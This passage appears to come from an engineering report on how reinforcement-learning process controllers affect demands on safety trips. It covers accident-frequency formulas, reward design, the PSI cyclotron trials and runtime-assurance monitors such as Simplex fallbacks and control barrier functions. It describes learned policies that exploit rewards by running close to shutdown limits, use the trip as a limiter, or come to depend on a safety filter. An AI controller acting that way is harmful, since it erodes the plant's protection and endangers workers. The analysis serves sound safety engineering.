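3. The average of this probability over all values of s is 1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT).

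Multiplying by the failure rate gives the accident frequency:

H = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

If DT is small, the bracket is close to DT/2 and the simple formula returns. If DT is large, the bracket approaches 1 and H approaches λ, because almost every failure then meets a demand before the next test. For the reactor, with λ = 0.00876 per year and T = 1 year:

| Demands per year | H, simple formula | H, full formula | Years between accidents |
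|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.00042 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0032 | 310 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.0070 | 140 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.0083 | 120 |
| 100 | 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44 | 0.0087 | 115 |

If demands on the shutdown system increase fiftyfold, from one in ten years to five a year, accidents increase only about 17-fold. Above five demands a year, the accident frequency hardly rises further.

The formula assumes that the trip is a single channel with a constant, low failure rate, that every proof test finds every fault, and that the plant stands still during repairs. It also assumes that successful trips do not wear out the valve and that demands arrive at random, independently of the trip's condition. That independence is doubtful if the same deposits slow both the controller's thermometer and the trip's. Learned controllers may also cause demands in bursts, for instance five in one week with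 an unfamiliar raw material and none for the rest of the year. For the same yearly average, bursts lead to fewer accidents than the formula gives, because the trip is probably either working for all five demands or broken for all five.

Other calculations give similar results. Tveit's *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (2015) lists accident rates from a model that follows a trip between its working, failed and repair states. For a plant that stops during repairs, these rates are within about 4% of the formula's. King uses a rougher version from the safety engineer Trevor Kletz, λ[1 − e^(−DT/2)], which assumes every failure happens with exactly half the interval left. It gives 0.0080 instead of 0.0070 at five demands a year. Zimmermann and Hildebrandt's *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* (2024) derives a closed formula that covers rare,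 medium and frequent demands.

#### The once-a-year boundary

The standards set different requirements for safety functions that face more than one demand per year. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls this distinction somewhat arbitrary, and the formula does not change abruptly at that point. Lundteigen and colleagues explain that above one demand per year, a SIL 2 function must tolerate the failure of any one device. The reactor's single thermometer and single shutdown valve would no longer qualify, even though the devices themselves had not changed. On the scale of failures per hour, the trip's rate of 10^−6 also puts it at the edge of SIL 1. IEC 61511 lets engineers use either scale for frequent demands and gives no guidance on which to choose.

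In slides collected in *SIL Slam 2023 Vortraege*, a set of German talks on functional safety, Andreas Hildebrandt argues for calculating both a safety function's failures per hour and its probability of failure on demand (PFD). In one example, a function faces a demand every 20 years and is tested every 50. It meets the SIL 1 limit on failures per hour but has an 82% chance of being broken when the first demand comes after 20 years. In another, a function faces a demand every 20 minutes and is tested daily. It meets the SIL 1 limit on PFD but would allow more than 72 accidents a year.

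#### More tests

The owner could try to offset frequent demands with more frequent tests. The bracket in the formula depends only on the product DT, so keeping it constant with fifty times the demands requires a test interval one-fiftieth as long. To get back to 0.00042 accidents a year at five demands a year, technicians would have to test the trip every week. Lundteigen and colleagues reach a similar result for a gas flare, where ten demands a year would require 18 tests a year. They consider testing many times a year unrealistic because it disrupts operation and wears out the equipment.

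Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011), in *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?*, consider it reasonable to count a successful activation as a test if it was harmless, such as routine use of a valve that also has a safety role, and a thorough inspection follows. They give no credit for demands in which safety is at stake. A valve that worked on one demand could seize the following week, and the fault might stay hidden until the valve fails on the next demand and an accident follows.

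### Is it only a reliability problem?

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025), Winther and Fredriksen of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology make the strongest case for not worrying about the demand rate. They argue that AI in a safety-critical system will often be "a reliability problem, not a safety problem". If a conventional safety function stands behind the AI, odd behaviour by the AI triggers that function, and the plant loses production but nobody is hurt. The evidence a company needs to show acceptable reliability is also much less demanding than the evidence for safety. Winther and Fredriksen warn that insisting on safe AI would rule out the most capable models, which are the hardest to verify.

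The formula supports much of this. However badly the AI controller behaves, the accident frequency cannot exceed λ, provided the trip can detect the hazard and act in time. Without an independent trip, every dangerous failure of the controller could end in a runaway. The accident frequency also rises more slowly than the number of demands, and an AI controller that prevented demands would lower it. An owner with five shutdowns a year also has a strong financial reason to fix the controller.

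For this reactor, though, the claim holds only up to about one demand every four years. Above that rate, the frequency is no longer tolerable, even with the bursting disc included. At five demands a year, it is 0.0070 × 0.01 = 0.00007, seven times the tolerable figure. Lost production is then the more visible problem, but the plant is also too dangerous by its owner's standard.

The claim would hold without this condition if the trip broke one-tenth as often. λ would then be 0.000876 per year, and even with a demand every day, the frequency of a burst tank would not exceed 0.0000088 per year. The owner could therefore ignore the demand rate for this hazard.

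Winther and Fredriksen do consider the demand rate. They assume that the existing control system trips the plant no more often than is acceptable, and they add a monitor that hands control back to the old logic if the AI performs badly. They also say that the change may affect safety. But the additional safety evidence they ask for is that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function. This evidence does not cover the number of demands, which is an input to the LOPA. If the monitor is needed to keep that number low, it is part of the plant's protection, and the caps on claimed reliability apply to it. Suppose the AI alone would cause five demands a year and the monitor is credited with the maximum reduction, a factor of 10. There would still be 0.5 demands a year, and the tank would burst almost twice as often as the owner tolerates. The owner would have to build the monitor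 to a SIL or improve the trip.

### What quiet years prove

The owner may object that the AI controller has run for three years without a single demand. If the true rate is D, the probability of no demands in t years is e^(−Dt). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

D ≤ 3.0/t

A controller with a demand rate above the bound would have had at least a 95% chance of causing a demand by now. Any rate up to the bound remains possible.

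| Time without a demand | 95% upper bound, demands per year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 36 |
| 1 year | 3.0 |
| 3 years | 1.0 |
| 12 years | 0.25 |
| 30 years | 0.1 |

Three years without a demand are therefore compatible with a rate of one demand a year, ten times the figure in the LOPA. The owner would need 12 demand-free years to support the highest rate the reactor can tolerate, and 30 to support the rate assumed in the LOPA. These figures are optimistic because they assume that future conditions will resemble past ones.

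Evidence that the assumed demand rate is too low can arrive much faster than evidence that it is correct. If the true rate were 0.1 per year, the chance of two or more demands in the first year would be only 0.5%, so two trips in that year would be strong evidence against the assumption. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, points out that the process industries cannot validate the assumed rate before operation, and that accidents can exceed the tolerable frequency if the real rate is higher. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires companies to record the rate they assumed. Someone should then compare that rate with the trip log. The comparison takes minutes and would reveal a very bad controller within months, but it would not reveal one that causes a demand every three years instead of every ten, even though such a controller roughly triples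 the accident frequency.

Retraining weakens the evidence further. Markussen and colleagues accept that software tends to improve with use, but only if the only changes are defect fixes, because other changes often have side effects. Retraining a learned policy may change its response to every input. If the owner retrains the controller every month and counts only the current version's record, the lowest rate the table supports is 36 demands a year. To carry over the earlier record, the owner needs a separate argument that the new version is no worse. Winther and Fredriksen mention statistical methods for building confidence from past safe operation, but expect statistical approaches to have limited value for assurance.

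They nevertheless see no obstacle to an AI that keeps learning while it runs, because their design treats it as a black box. Retraining the controller does not affect the trip's PFD, since it does not wear out a valve, but it can change the demand rate, so their reasoning fails if the LOPA relies on a low one. An owner who wants to retrain freely should pay for a trip that is good enough at any demand rate. Otherwise, the owner needs a reason to believe, for each new version of the controller, that demands will stay rare.

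Pooling experience across reactors helps less than it seems to. Ten identical reactors running the same version for three years would provide 30 reactor-years, nominally enough for a bound of 0.1. But if they all use the same raw materials and run in the same weather, most of those reactor-years cover the same operating conditions.

The failure rate of the trip has the same statistical problem, since no single plant runs long enough to measure a rate of one failure in 114 years. Engineers instead estimate such rates from data on many similar devices, which works reasonably well for mass-produced valves and thermometers. They can't do this for a learned policy because there is no comparable population of policies trained for this reactor.

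### When the trip is already disabled

All these figures assume that a proof test leaves the trip in working order. At the Buncefield oil depot north of London, a test left a storage tank's independent high-level switch inoperative. On 11 December 2005, the tank's level gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling the tank with petrol, so the operators' screens showed a steady level as the petrol rose. The switch should have stopped the flow, but it did nothing. More than 250,000 litres overflowed, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

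The official investigation traced the switch's failure to a missing padlock. The switch had a lever for testing, and the padlock held the lever in the working position. The supplier had not made this clear to the people who installed and maintained the switch, and they left the padlock off, which disabled the switch. The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the end of August, so the plant had been relying on its last safeguard far more than was acceptable.

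An alarm can pass its test and still fail when it is needed. In the same German slides, Ingo Rolle describes a smaller case, a tank with a level sensor that was supposed to sound a horn before the tank overflowed. The program relied on another system to reset an internal marker after each alarm, but nobody had documented this. The horn therefore worked only once after the controller was switched on, during the test. When the tank later overfilled, the horn stayed silent, and the truck driver noticed liquid running out through the insulation.

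Such errors can add more to the PFD than all the hardware failures in the calculation combined. Suppose technicians leave the reactor's trip disabled after one test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test or demand. The PFD rises from 0.0044 to about 0.014, which takes the trip out of the SIL 2 band. At five demands a year, the accident frequency rises from 0.0070 to 0.017.

Weekly testing now makes accidents more frequent, though it earlier looked like an expensive but effective answer to frequent demands. Fifty tests a year leave the trip disabled for a week about once every two years, and each of those weeks has a 10% chance of a demand. The accident frequency rises to about 0.048 a year, nearly three times the figure with yearly tests. Having a second person confirm after each test that the trip is back in service would protect this reactor better than testing it more often.

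## How AI controllers behave near the shutdown limits

An AI controller's training affects how often the safety system shuts down the plant. Markussen and colleagues advise developers to train the controller not to challenge the limits that activate the safety functions, because it would otherwise cause unnecessary shutdowns. This advice can conflict with the reason for buying the controller, since a plant often earns most when it runs close to one of those limits.

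### Why a better controller may run closer to the limit

The hypothetical reactor's reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, so a reward for output keeps rising with temperature. If the reward does not penalize heat, the controller scores best at the highest temperature that does not trip the plant. A reward for saving energy can have the same effect, because a warmer reactor may need less cooling water. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which co-developed Yokogawa's learning algorithm, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning.

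Conventional optimisers also move plants towards their limits. Advanced process control, for example, uses a model of the process to adjust the setpoints of ordinary loops. Yokogawa notes that this reduces fluctuations, so a plant can operate closer to its performance limits. Engineers usually choose how much margin to leave and can look it up in the configuration. A learned policy's margin results from the reward, the simulator and the training run, so it may change from one version to the next without anyone choosing it.

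Developers can train the controller with the limit as a constraint, but Bloor and colleagues warn that the usual framework satisfies constraints only on average, which is not enough for most engineering systems. A reactor that averages 100 °C can still pass 110 °C every day. A stricter framework caps the probability of being beyond the limit at each step. Even with a cap of 0.1%, a policy that acts once a minute could be beyond the limit for about 526 minutes a year.

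### How often the temperature crosses the limit

For a temperature that fluctuates around a steady mean, Rice's formula gives the number of times per year that it rises through a limit:

N = N₀ × e^(−k²/2)

N₀ is the number of times per year that the temperature rises through its mean, and k is the distance from the mean to the limit in standard deviations. The formula assumes that the temperature varies smoothly and that its fluctuations follow a bell curve, with statistical properties that don't change over time.

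Under the old loop, the reactor averages 90 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, so the 20 °C margin is 5 standard deviations. If the temperature rises through its mean three times an hour, N₀ is 26,280 per year and N is about 0.1 per year, which is the demand rate the owner assumed in the risk analysis.

The AI controller holds the temperature steadier, with a standard deviation of 3 °C, but raises the mean by 8 °C to increase output. The margin is now 12 °C, or 4 standard deviations. If N₀ stays the same, crossings increase by a factor of e^((25 − 16)/2) = e^4.5, or about 90.

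| Controller | Mean | Standard deviation | Margin in standard deviations | Crossings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old loop | 90 °C | 4 °C | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| AI controller, mean raised by 8 °C | 98 °C | 3 °C | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| AI controller, mean raised by 5 °C | 95 °C | 3 °C | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| AI controller, old mean | 90 °C | 3 °C | 6.7 | 0.000006 |

The steadier control would have paid for a rise of 5 °C. The last 3 °C cause the entire increase in crossings. At the old mean, the AI controller would have made crossings about 17,000 times rarer than the old loop did. (By the formula for frequent demands, accidents at the higher mean increase only about 18-fold.)

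The figure in the last row is too low to be a realistic demand rate. Ordinary fluctuations would almost never trip such a reactor, but the formula leaves out faults such as a failed cooling pump, which still would. Real fluctuations may also reach extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts. The formula is more useful for comparing two ways of running the same reactor than for predicting how often either will trip.

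### How trips enter training

Some simulators do not include a trip. The policy is then penalized hardly more for a brief excursion to 112 °C than for one to 108 °C, and it can bring the temperature back down and continue. On the real plant, the excursion to 112 °C would shut down the reactor.

Developers can instead end the training episode when the temperature reaches the trip limit. This discourages trips if the policy earns points for every minute of operation, because a trip forfeits the points still to come. But if every minute adds a penalty, a policy that controls the reactor badly can improve its score by tripping it early.

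Even with positive scores, the deterrent may be weak, because most algorithms discount future rewards. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and one-minute steps, a full day of lost production counts as much as about 100 undiscounted minutes.

Researchers disagree about when to end a training episode. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) argues that a simulation should stop after an unrecoverable event such as a crash, because the agent would otherwise have to learn what to do in situations that could not occur. But *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) found that ending an episode at every broken constraint could prevent a simulated drone's policy from converging. A trip is less final than a crash but more disruptive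 than a broken constraint, because the plant takes hours to recover.

A fixed penalty for each trip is more direct, but the developers have to choose its size. Suppose running the reactor one degree hotter earns as much per year as one trip costs in lost production, and the penalty equals this cost. The policy then gains from raising the temperature until one more degree would add one trip a year. With a standard deviation of 3 °C, it reaches that point at a mean of 96.2 °C, with about 0.65 trips a year. This mean is the best choice commercially, but its trip rate is more than six times the rate in the risk analysis. To make the policy stop at 95 °C, the developers would have to set the penalty at about six times the commercial cost of a trip.

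The policy needs enough trips to learn from. At 0.1 trips a year and one step a minute, a simulation runs for about 5 million steps between trips. A penalty that begins well below the limit, for example at 103 °C, would give the policy far more information.

Penalising a policy for breaking limits during training does not guarantee that it will respect them. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, trained policies for a simulated polymerisation reactor and penalised every broken constraint heavily. One constraint limited the temperature the contents would reach if all the remaining reactant reacted without cooling, which reflects a build-up of reactant that a temperature reading does not show. Of 288 policies that set the feed and cooling directly, only 58 finished all 50 test batches in the permitted time.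 Only two of those 58 broke constraints in less than 5% of the observed states, and the better one did so in 1.54%.

The researchers also trained policies that could change only the parameters of an existing operating recipe and its control loops, such as the temperature setpoint in each phase. For each of three rewards, the best of these policies broke no constraint in the test batches and finished them over an hour faster on average than the manually tuned recipe. The penalties were similar, so restricting the actions probably explains most of the difference. This favours AI controllers that choose setpoints over those that move valves, at least where engineers already have a sound recipe.

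### Policies that rely on a limiter

A limiter, which researchers call a safety filter or run time assurance, checks each command and corrects or replaces any that would break a limit. Using one during training avoids most of the dangerous trial and error. In drone simulations by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, policies trained with a limiter broke constraints in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 83% for unpenalised policies trained without one.

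The drawback is that the policy may never learn to stay within the limits by itself. The researchers tested this by removing the limiter after training. The drone had to fly a figure of eight, and a perfect flight scored 250. In some versions, the training also penalised the policy in proportion to the square of each correction:

| Training | Score with limiter | Score without limiter |
|---|---|---|
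| No limiter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Limiter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Limiter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Limiter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Limiter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy with the best score in normal use was almost useless without its limiter. Making the penalty ten times larger removed this dependence and lowered the score by about three points, although scores without the limiter varied widely. The limiter was still necessary, because every policy broke constraints without it. In flights with a real drone, training with the limiter raised the score by up to 20%, but the limiter stayed on during those flights.

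Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents with different algorithms and limiters and tested each with and without a limiter. They concluded that training with a limiter always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the limiter and its penalty tripled one measure of how far a simulated quadrotor strayed from its target.

Other researchers treat this dependence as a strength. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the policy's reward and lets the policy adapt to the limiter's interventions. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot policies train with the limiter they will later use and learn to avoid unnecessary corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a limiter need not reduce a policy's eventual performance.

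These results apply only while the limiter is in service. In a plant, a technician may switch it off, or a software update may disable it. The reactor then loses a check on its controller, and the controller also performs far worse than it did in any test. The owner should therefore count the loss of the limiter as a separate cause of demands, and test the policy without it in the simulator to see how serious that cause is.

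Training can accidentally teach a controller to use a trip as a limiter. If the simulator models a trip as a burst of emergency cooling after which production resumes at once, the policy may learn to run the reactor hot and let the trip cool it. In the real plant, each use of this strategy would be a demand on the safety function, followed by a restart.

### Unfamiliar conditions and drift

A policy's behaviour near the limit can also change after training, because the plant changes. Markussen and colleagues call this model deterioration and list altered equipment, new operating procedures and unfamiliar data among its causes. Suppliers promise only limited protection against it. Yokogawa, for example, says its autonomous control AI can handle situations it has not encountered before "to a certain extent".

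When a controller runs close to the limit, a small deterioration can cause many more trips. If wear on the cooling valve raises the standard deviation from 3 °C to 3.3 °C, the reactor that averages 98 °C crosses its trip limit 35 times a year instead of nine. A few weeks of readings are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation, so an owner who tracks the margin in standard deviations can notice such a change without waiting for trips.

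Markussen and colleagues recommend regular evaluation and, where necessary, retraining, but they warn of feedback loops in which a model's output shapes the data it later learns from. A controller that has kept the reactor between 94 °C and 102 °C for a year has produced almost no data about 108 °C. A policy retrained only on that year's data may handle normal operation better but large disturbances worse. Developers should therefore keep older records and simulated disturbances in the training data, and treat each new version as a change to the plant.

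### Reinforcement learning on the PSI cyclotron

The most detailed public record of a learned controller encountering real protective limits comes from a particle accelerator. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) describes how a learned policy tuned a cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institut (PSI) in Switzerland in April and May 2025. The cyclotron accelerates protons in a widening spiral, and protons that stray from the beam can make the machine's parts radioactive. Every 10 seconds, the policy adjusted 14 settings, mainly magnet currents, to keep the beam in step with the accelerating voltage and limit proton losses.

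The team kept the machine's standard protection and added interlocks that responded to invalid measurements of the beam's timing, excessive losses, or a change of more than 20% in the extracted current. At the first interlock, the system returned to the last valid settings with a small random change, so that it would not repeat the same mistake. If the beam did not recover in time, a second interlock stopped the policy and held the machine in a safe mode until the current had been stable for at least 40 seconds. The policy also received a large penalty in training for each interlock.

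The researchers trained on the real machine, but with a weak beam of 20 microamperes and within ranges that they had chosen by hand to leave room before the interlocks. They repeated the training for five configurations, which differ in how many turns the protons make:

| Turns | Starting point | Hours until the policy converged | Interlocks | Of these, after convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | No prior training | 4.0 | 21 | 3 |
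| 73 | Trained on a model of past operation | 2.3 | 12 | 0 |
| 74 | Policy from 73 turns | 5.8 | 51 | 3 |
| 89 | No prior training | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | No prior training | 2.1 | 4 | 1 |

(The paper's own summary table marks the 89-turn run as pretrained, but the text says that it started from scratch.)

The policies caused 81 interlocks in about 15 hours, or one every 11 minutes, before they converged. A process plant could not accept demands at close to this rate, which is a strong reason to train on a simulator first. The counts combine both stages of the interlock, so they do not show how often the second stage had to stop the policy.

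Prior training helped only when the conditions matched. The policy trained at 73 turns caused more interlocks at 74 turns than any other run, although the two configurations look almost identical. Operators had made the same change in 9 minutes with three interlocks. The comparison is loose, because the operators had years of experience and only had to set up the machine, but it shows that a small change in settings is a poor guide to whether a policy will transfer. At 89 turns, the policy pretrained on past data was less stable than the one trained from scratch.

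After training, the team switched off learning and random exploration and left the policies in control overnight in three configurations. The policies corrected deliberate disturbances and caused no interlocks. If each run lasted the planned 12 hours, the total is 36 hours. By the rule for event-free periods, this supports only the claim that the rate is below one interlock every 12 hours. During the 74-turn night, beam losses rose gradually, which the interlock count alone would not have revealed. Half an hour of retraining the next day brought the losses back almost to zero.

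The researchers finally raised the current to 800 microamperes, 40 times the training level, without retraining. The policy restored the beam within five steps each time and triggered no interlocks. However, some of the random starting settings triggered interlocks before the policy could act. The team then narrowed the range of permitted settings and reduced the largest permitted step, so the good result is due to both the policy and these tighter limits.

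### What the industrial operators disclose

Commercial plants have run learned controllers for much longer than the cyclotron did, but their owners publish less about protective actions. The best-documented case is the distillation column, now owned by ENEOS Materials, from the 35-day test in 2022. Before the test, operators adjusted two of its valves about every 15 minutes. According to Yokogawa (2023), the AI controller cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control and worked despite a difference of about 40 °C between winter and summer temperatures.

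Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, described the safeguards for the company's reinforcement learning model at a Yokogawa conference in 2026. Operators entered the model's recommendations by hand for six months before it took direct control, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa. Fixed rules then limited its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off. Sakura said the model "was never the only safety barrier" and had run for more than four years without causing any problems.

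The plant's staff give a less polished account in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. One says they had no worries because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could return to normal control at any time. Another recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. The operators were nervous because it "could do things with the valves that they had not thought of". They have since become comfortable with it, and one employee puts its reliability at 100%.

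The accounts differ on whether the model changed. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement and a company vice president in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023) say the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. According to staff, a new, more stable version started in April 2022 after such a shutdown. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. Either way, the four-year record covers more than one version.

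None of these accounts states how often the column tripped, how close it ran to its trip limits, how often operators switched off the AI after the first 35 days, or which interlocks protect the column. A footnote to the 2022 announcement, apparently explaining "interlock", describes a mechanism that prevents start-up until certain conditions are met, which is not a trip. Even four years without a demand on the shutdown system would support only a demand rate below 0.75 a year.

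The case also provides little evidence about controllers that push towards a limit, because the model keeps the liquid level within 5% of a target and saves steam by using more waste heat. The staff want to narrow the band to 2%. If they do this without changing the target, high or low levels should cause fewer demands on the shutdown system.

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant may be a harder test. Yokogawa reports that its agents there cut power use by about 5% and saved steam and amine, and that operators intervene much less often. Circulating less amine could leave less spare capacity to absorb a sudden rise in acid gas. The announcement gives no trip counts or operating margins from before or after the change.

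## Checks and fallback controllers that act before a shutdown

When the hypothetical reactor reaches 110 °C, the trip protects the tank, but the plant loses hours of production, and each demand on the trip is another chance for it to fail. An extra layer can act earlier, for example at 105 °C, and correct the AI controller while the reactor keeps running. This is meant to reduce both the number of demands and the lost production. Researchers call such layers runtime assurance. Examples include the limiters in the drone experiments, fallback controllers and command gates.

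### Handing over to a fallback controller

The best-known form is the Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. A monitor watches the process while the AI controller runs it. If the process comes too close to a limit, a switch gives control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the fallback doesn't have to do everything the advanced controller does. The reactor's old temperature loop might therefore be good enough, even though the reactor makes less product under it.

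*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an automatic system that took over from a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This manoeuvre was far simpler than flying the mission and required no information about why the pilot had stopped flying.

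#### The switching condition

A monitor that waits until the process breaks a limit is too late. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. The monitor therefore needs the safe set S, which contains only the states from which the fallback controller can keep the process within its limits. At each step, the rule is:

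u = u_AI, if F(x, u_AI) is in S

u = u_fallback, otherwise

Here x is the current state, u_AI is the AI controller's command, and F predicts the state one step later. If the predicted state is in S, the command passes. Otherwise the fallback controller acts, which keeps the process in S by the definition of S. A process that starts in S therefore never leaves it, whatever the AI controller's commands. This argument does not depend on any property of the AI controller, so engineers do not have to repeat it after retraining.

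In the larger version of the reactor, physical limits on the valves keep the temperature from rising faster than 4 °C per minute. Suppose the fallback controller can slow the rise by 1 °C per minute in every minute. If it takes over at temperature T while the temperature is rising by r °C per minute, then:

peak = T + r²/2

S contains the states for which this peak stays below 110 °C. The monitor checks once a minute. At 100 °C, with the temperature rising by 3 °C per minute, two possible commands have different outcomes:

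| AI controller's command | Predicted state after one minute | Peak if the fallback takes over then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rise at 3 °C/min | 103.0 °C | 107.5 °C | The command passes |
| Increase the rise to 4 °C/min | 103.5 °C | 111.5 °C | The fallback takes over now |

An immediate takeover limits the peak to 104.5 °C.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If deposits on the cooling jacket halve the fallback's braking power, a takeover at 103 °C, with the temperature rising at 3 °C per minute, leads to a peak of 112 °C, and the reactor trips. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its model. Designers can allow for such deviations by shrinking S, but the fallback then takes over more often.

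Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this drawback. An estimate of S that is too large is unsafe, while one that is too small takes control from the advanced controller earlier than necessary. Their design recalculates S for current conditions and can choose among several fallback controllers. On a mobile robot, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Computing time would not be an obstacle for a reactor that changes over minutes, but it is harder to get an accurate model of what the fallback can do.

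#### Handing control back

A monitor can return control to the AI controller as soon as the process is back in S, much as the Darmstadt heating network does. If the AI controller still issues the commands that led to the takeover, control may switch back and forth between it and the fallback. Alternatively, the monitor can latch the fallback until a separate condition holds, such as ten minutes below 95 °C. For the reactor, it would also make sense to require an operator's approval before returning control after a second takeover on the same day.

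Frequent takeovers can also make people less willing to use the system. The developers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. Plant operators may also switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting production for no visible reason.

On the reactor, losing the monitor's temperature signal should cause a handover from the AI controller to the old loop. The F-16 follows a different rule. Its system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a wrong manoeuvre could itself cause a crash. The same rule on the reactor would leave the AI controller unsupervised whenever the monitor lost its signal, and the old loop is a reasonable controller to use while the monitor is broken.

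### With and without a separate safety function

Winther and Fredriksen apply this idea to plants that already have a working control system. In each cycle, their monitor selects either the AI or the old control logic to act. They consider one plant with a separate safety function and one without. In the first, the monitor and the old logic only have to keep the AI from tripping the plant too often.

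The other plant has no separate safety function. Its old control logic was itself responsible for safety, so the monitor and that logic must now provide it together. Winther and Fredriksen require support for three claims:

1. The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds, and transfers control before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The old control logic can avoid an unsafe state from the moment it receives control.
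3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old logic fail at this task.

They expect control theory to support the first two claims and regard the third as a familiar kind of problem. For the reactor, the second claim looks hardest to support. The old loop moves only the cooling-water valve and has never controlled a tank that another controller had filled with unreacted material. If the switch returned only the cooling valve to the old loop, the feed valve would stay wherever the AI controller had left it. The handover has to set a defined position for every valve the AI controller can move, and the engineers have to show that the old loop can control the reactor from that state. The third claim would fail if, for example, the AI controller could write to the old loop's setpoint or its running sum of past errors.

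Winther and Fredriksen prefer the plant with a separate safety function but consider the plant without one viable in many situations, depending on how fast the process changes. If nothing else prevents an explosion, the monitor, the switch and the old logic are carrying out a safety function, so they must also meet the corresponding SIL.

Their monitor checks the state of the process instead of the AI's output. They argue that this gives the AI the most freedom, because the monitor intervenes only at the last possible moment and does not reject a clever command for being unusual. But a monitor that ignores the command has to allow for the worst possible one until its next check. In the example above, it would have to take over at 100 °C even if the AI controller had requested nothing unusual. Checking every second instead of every minute would almost eliminate the difference.

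*AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems* (Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer, 2022) also describes a way to combine the two controllers without a switch. The conventional controller sets the output, and the AI may adjust it only within fixed bounds. If the reactor's conventional controller sets the cooling valve to 60%, the AI could move it to anywhere between 55% and 65%. This avoids having to decide when to switch, which Schöning and colleagues call the non-trivial part of a fallback design. It also lets engineers test the AI's largest possible influence. The conventional controller would gradually cancel a constant wrong adjustment, as long as the valve had room to move. However, the bounds mean that the AI can improve the process only a little.

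### Correcting a command with a control barrier function

A fallback controller replaces the AI controller's command completely. A control barrier function changes it as little as possible. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. Engineers choose a function h of the plant's state that is positive while the plant is safe and zero at the limit. In the simple form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses, a filter admits only commands that satisfy:

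dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The constant α is positive. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) interprets the inequality as requiring that the margin h shrink no faster than an exponential decay. Almost any command satisfies this when h is large, but once h reaches zero it may not shrink at all. The filter chooses the qualifying command closest to the one the AI controller requested.

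Suppose the filter is to keep the reactor below 108 °C, just short of the trip limit. Then h = 108 − T, and with α = 0.5 per minute the condition becomes:

dT/dt ≤ 0.5 × (108 − T)

Suppose also that the cooling is constant and that a feed valve opening of u percent changes the temperature by 0.08u − 4 °C per minute. The filter then allows the following:

| Temperature | Fastest permitted rise | Largest permitted feed opening |
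|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 4 °C/min | 100% |
| 104 °C | 2 °C/min | 75% |
| 106 °C | 1 °C/min | 62.5% |
| 108 °C | 0 °C/min | 50% |

At 104 °C, a request for 60% feed passes unchanged, but a request for 90% is reduced to 75%. If the AI controller always requests full feed, the temperature keeps approaching 108 °C but never reaches it.

That result depends on the model being accurate. If warmer cooling water makes the real temperature rise 1 °C per minute faster than the model predicts, the temperature settles where 0.5 × (108 − T) + 1 = 0, which is at 110 °C, the trip limit. The overshoot above 108 °C equals the model error divided by α, so a larger α reduces the overshoot but also lets the temperature approach 108 °C faster. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to errors of this kind.

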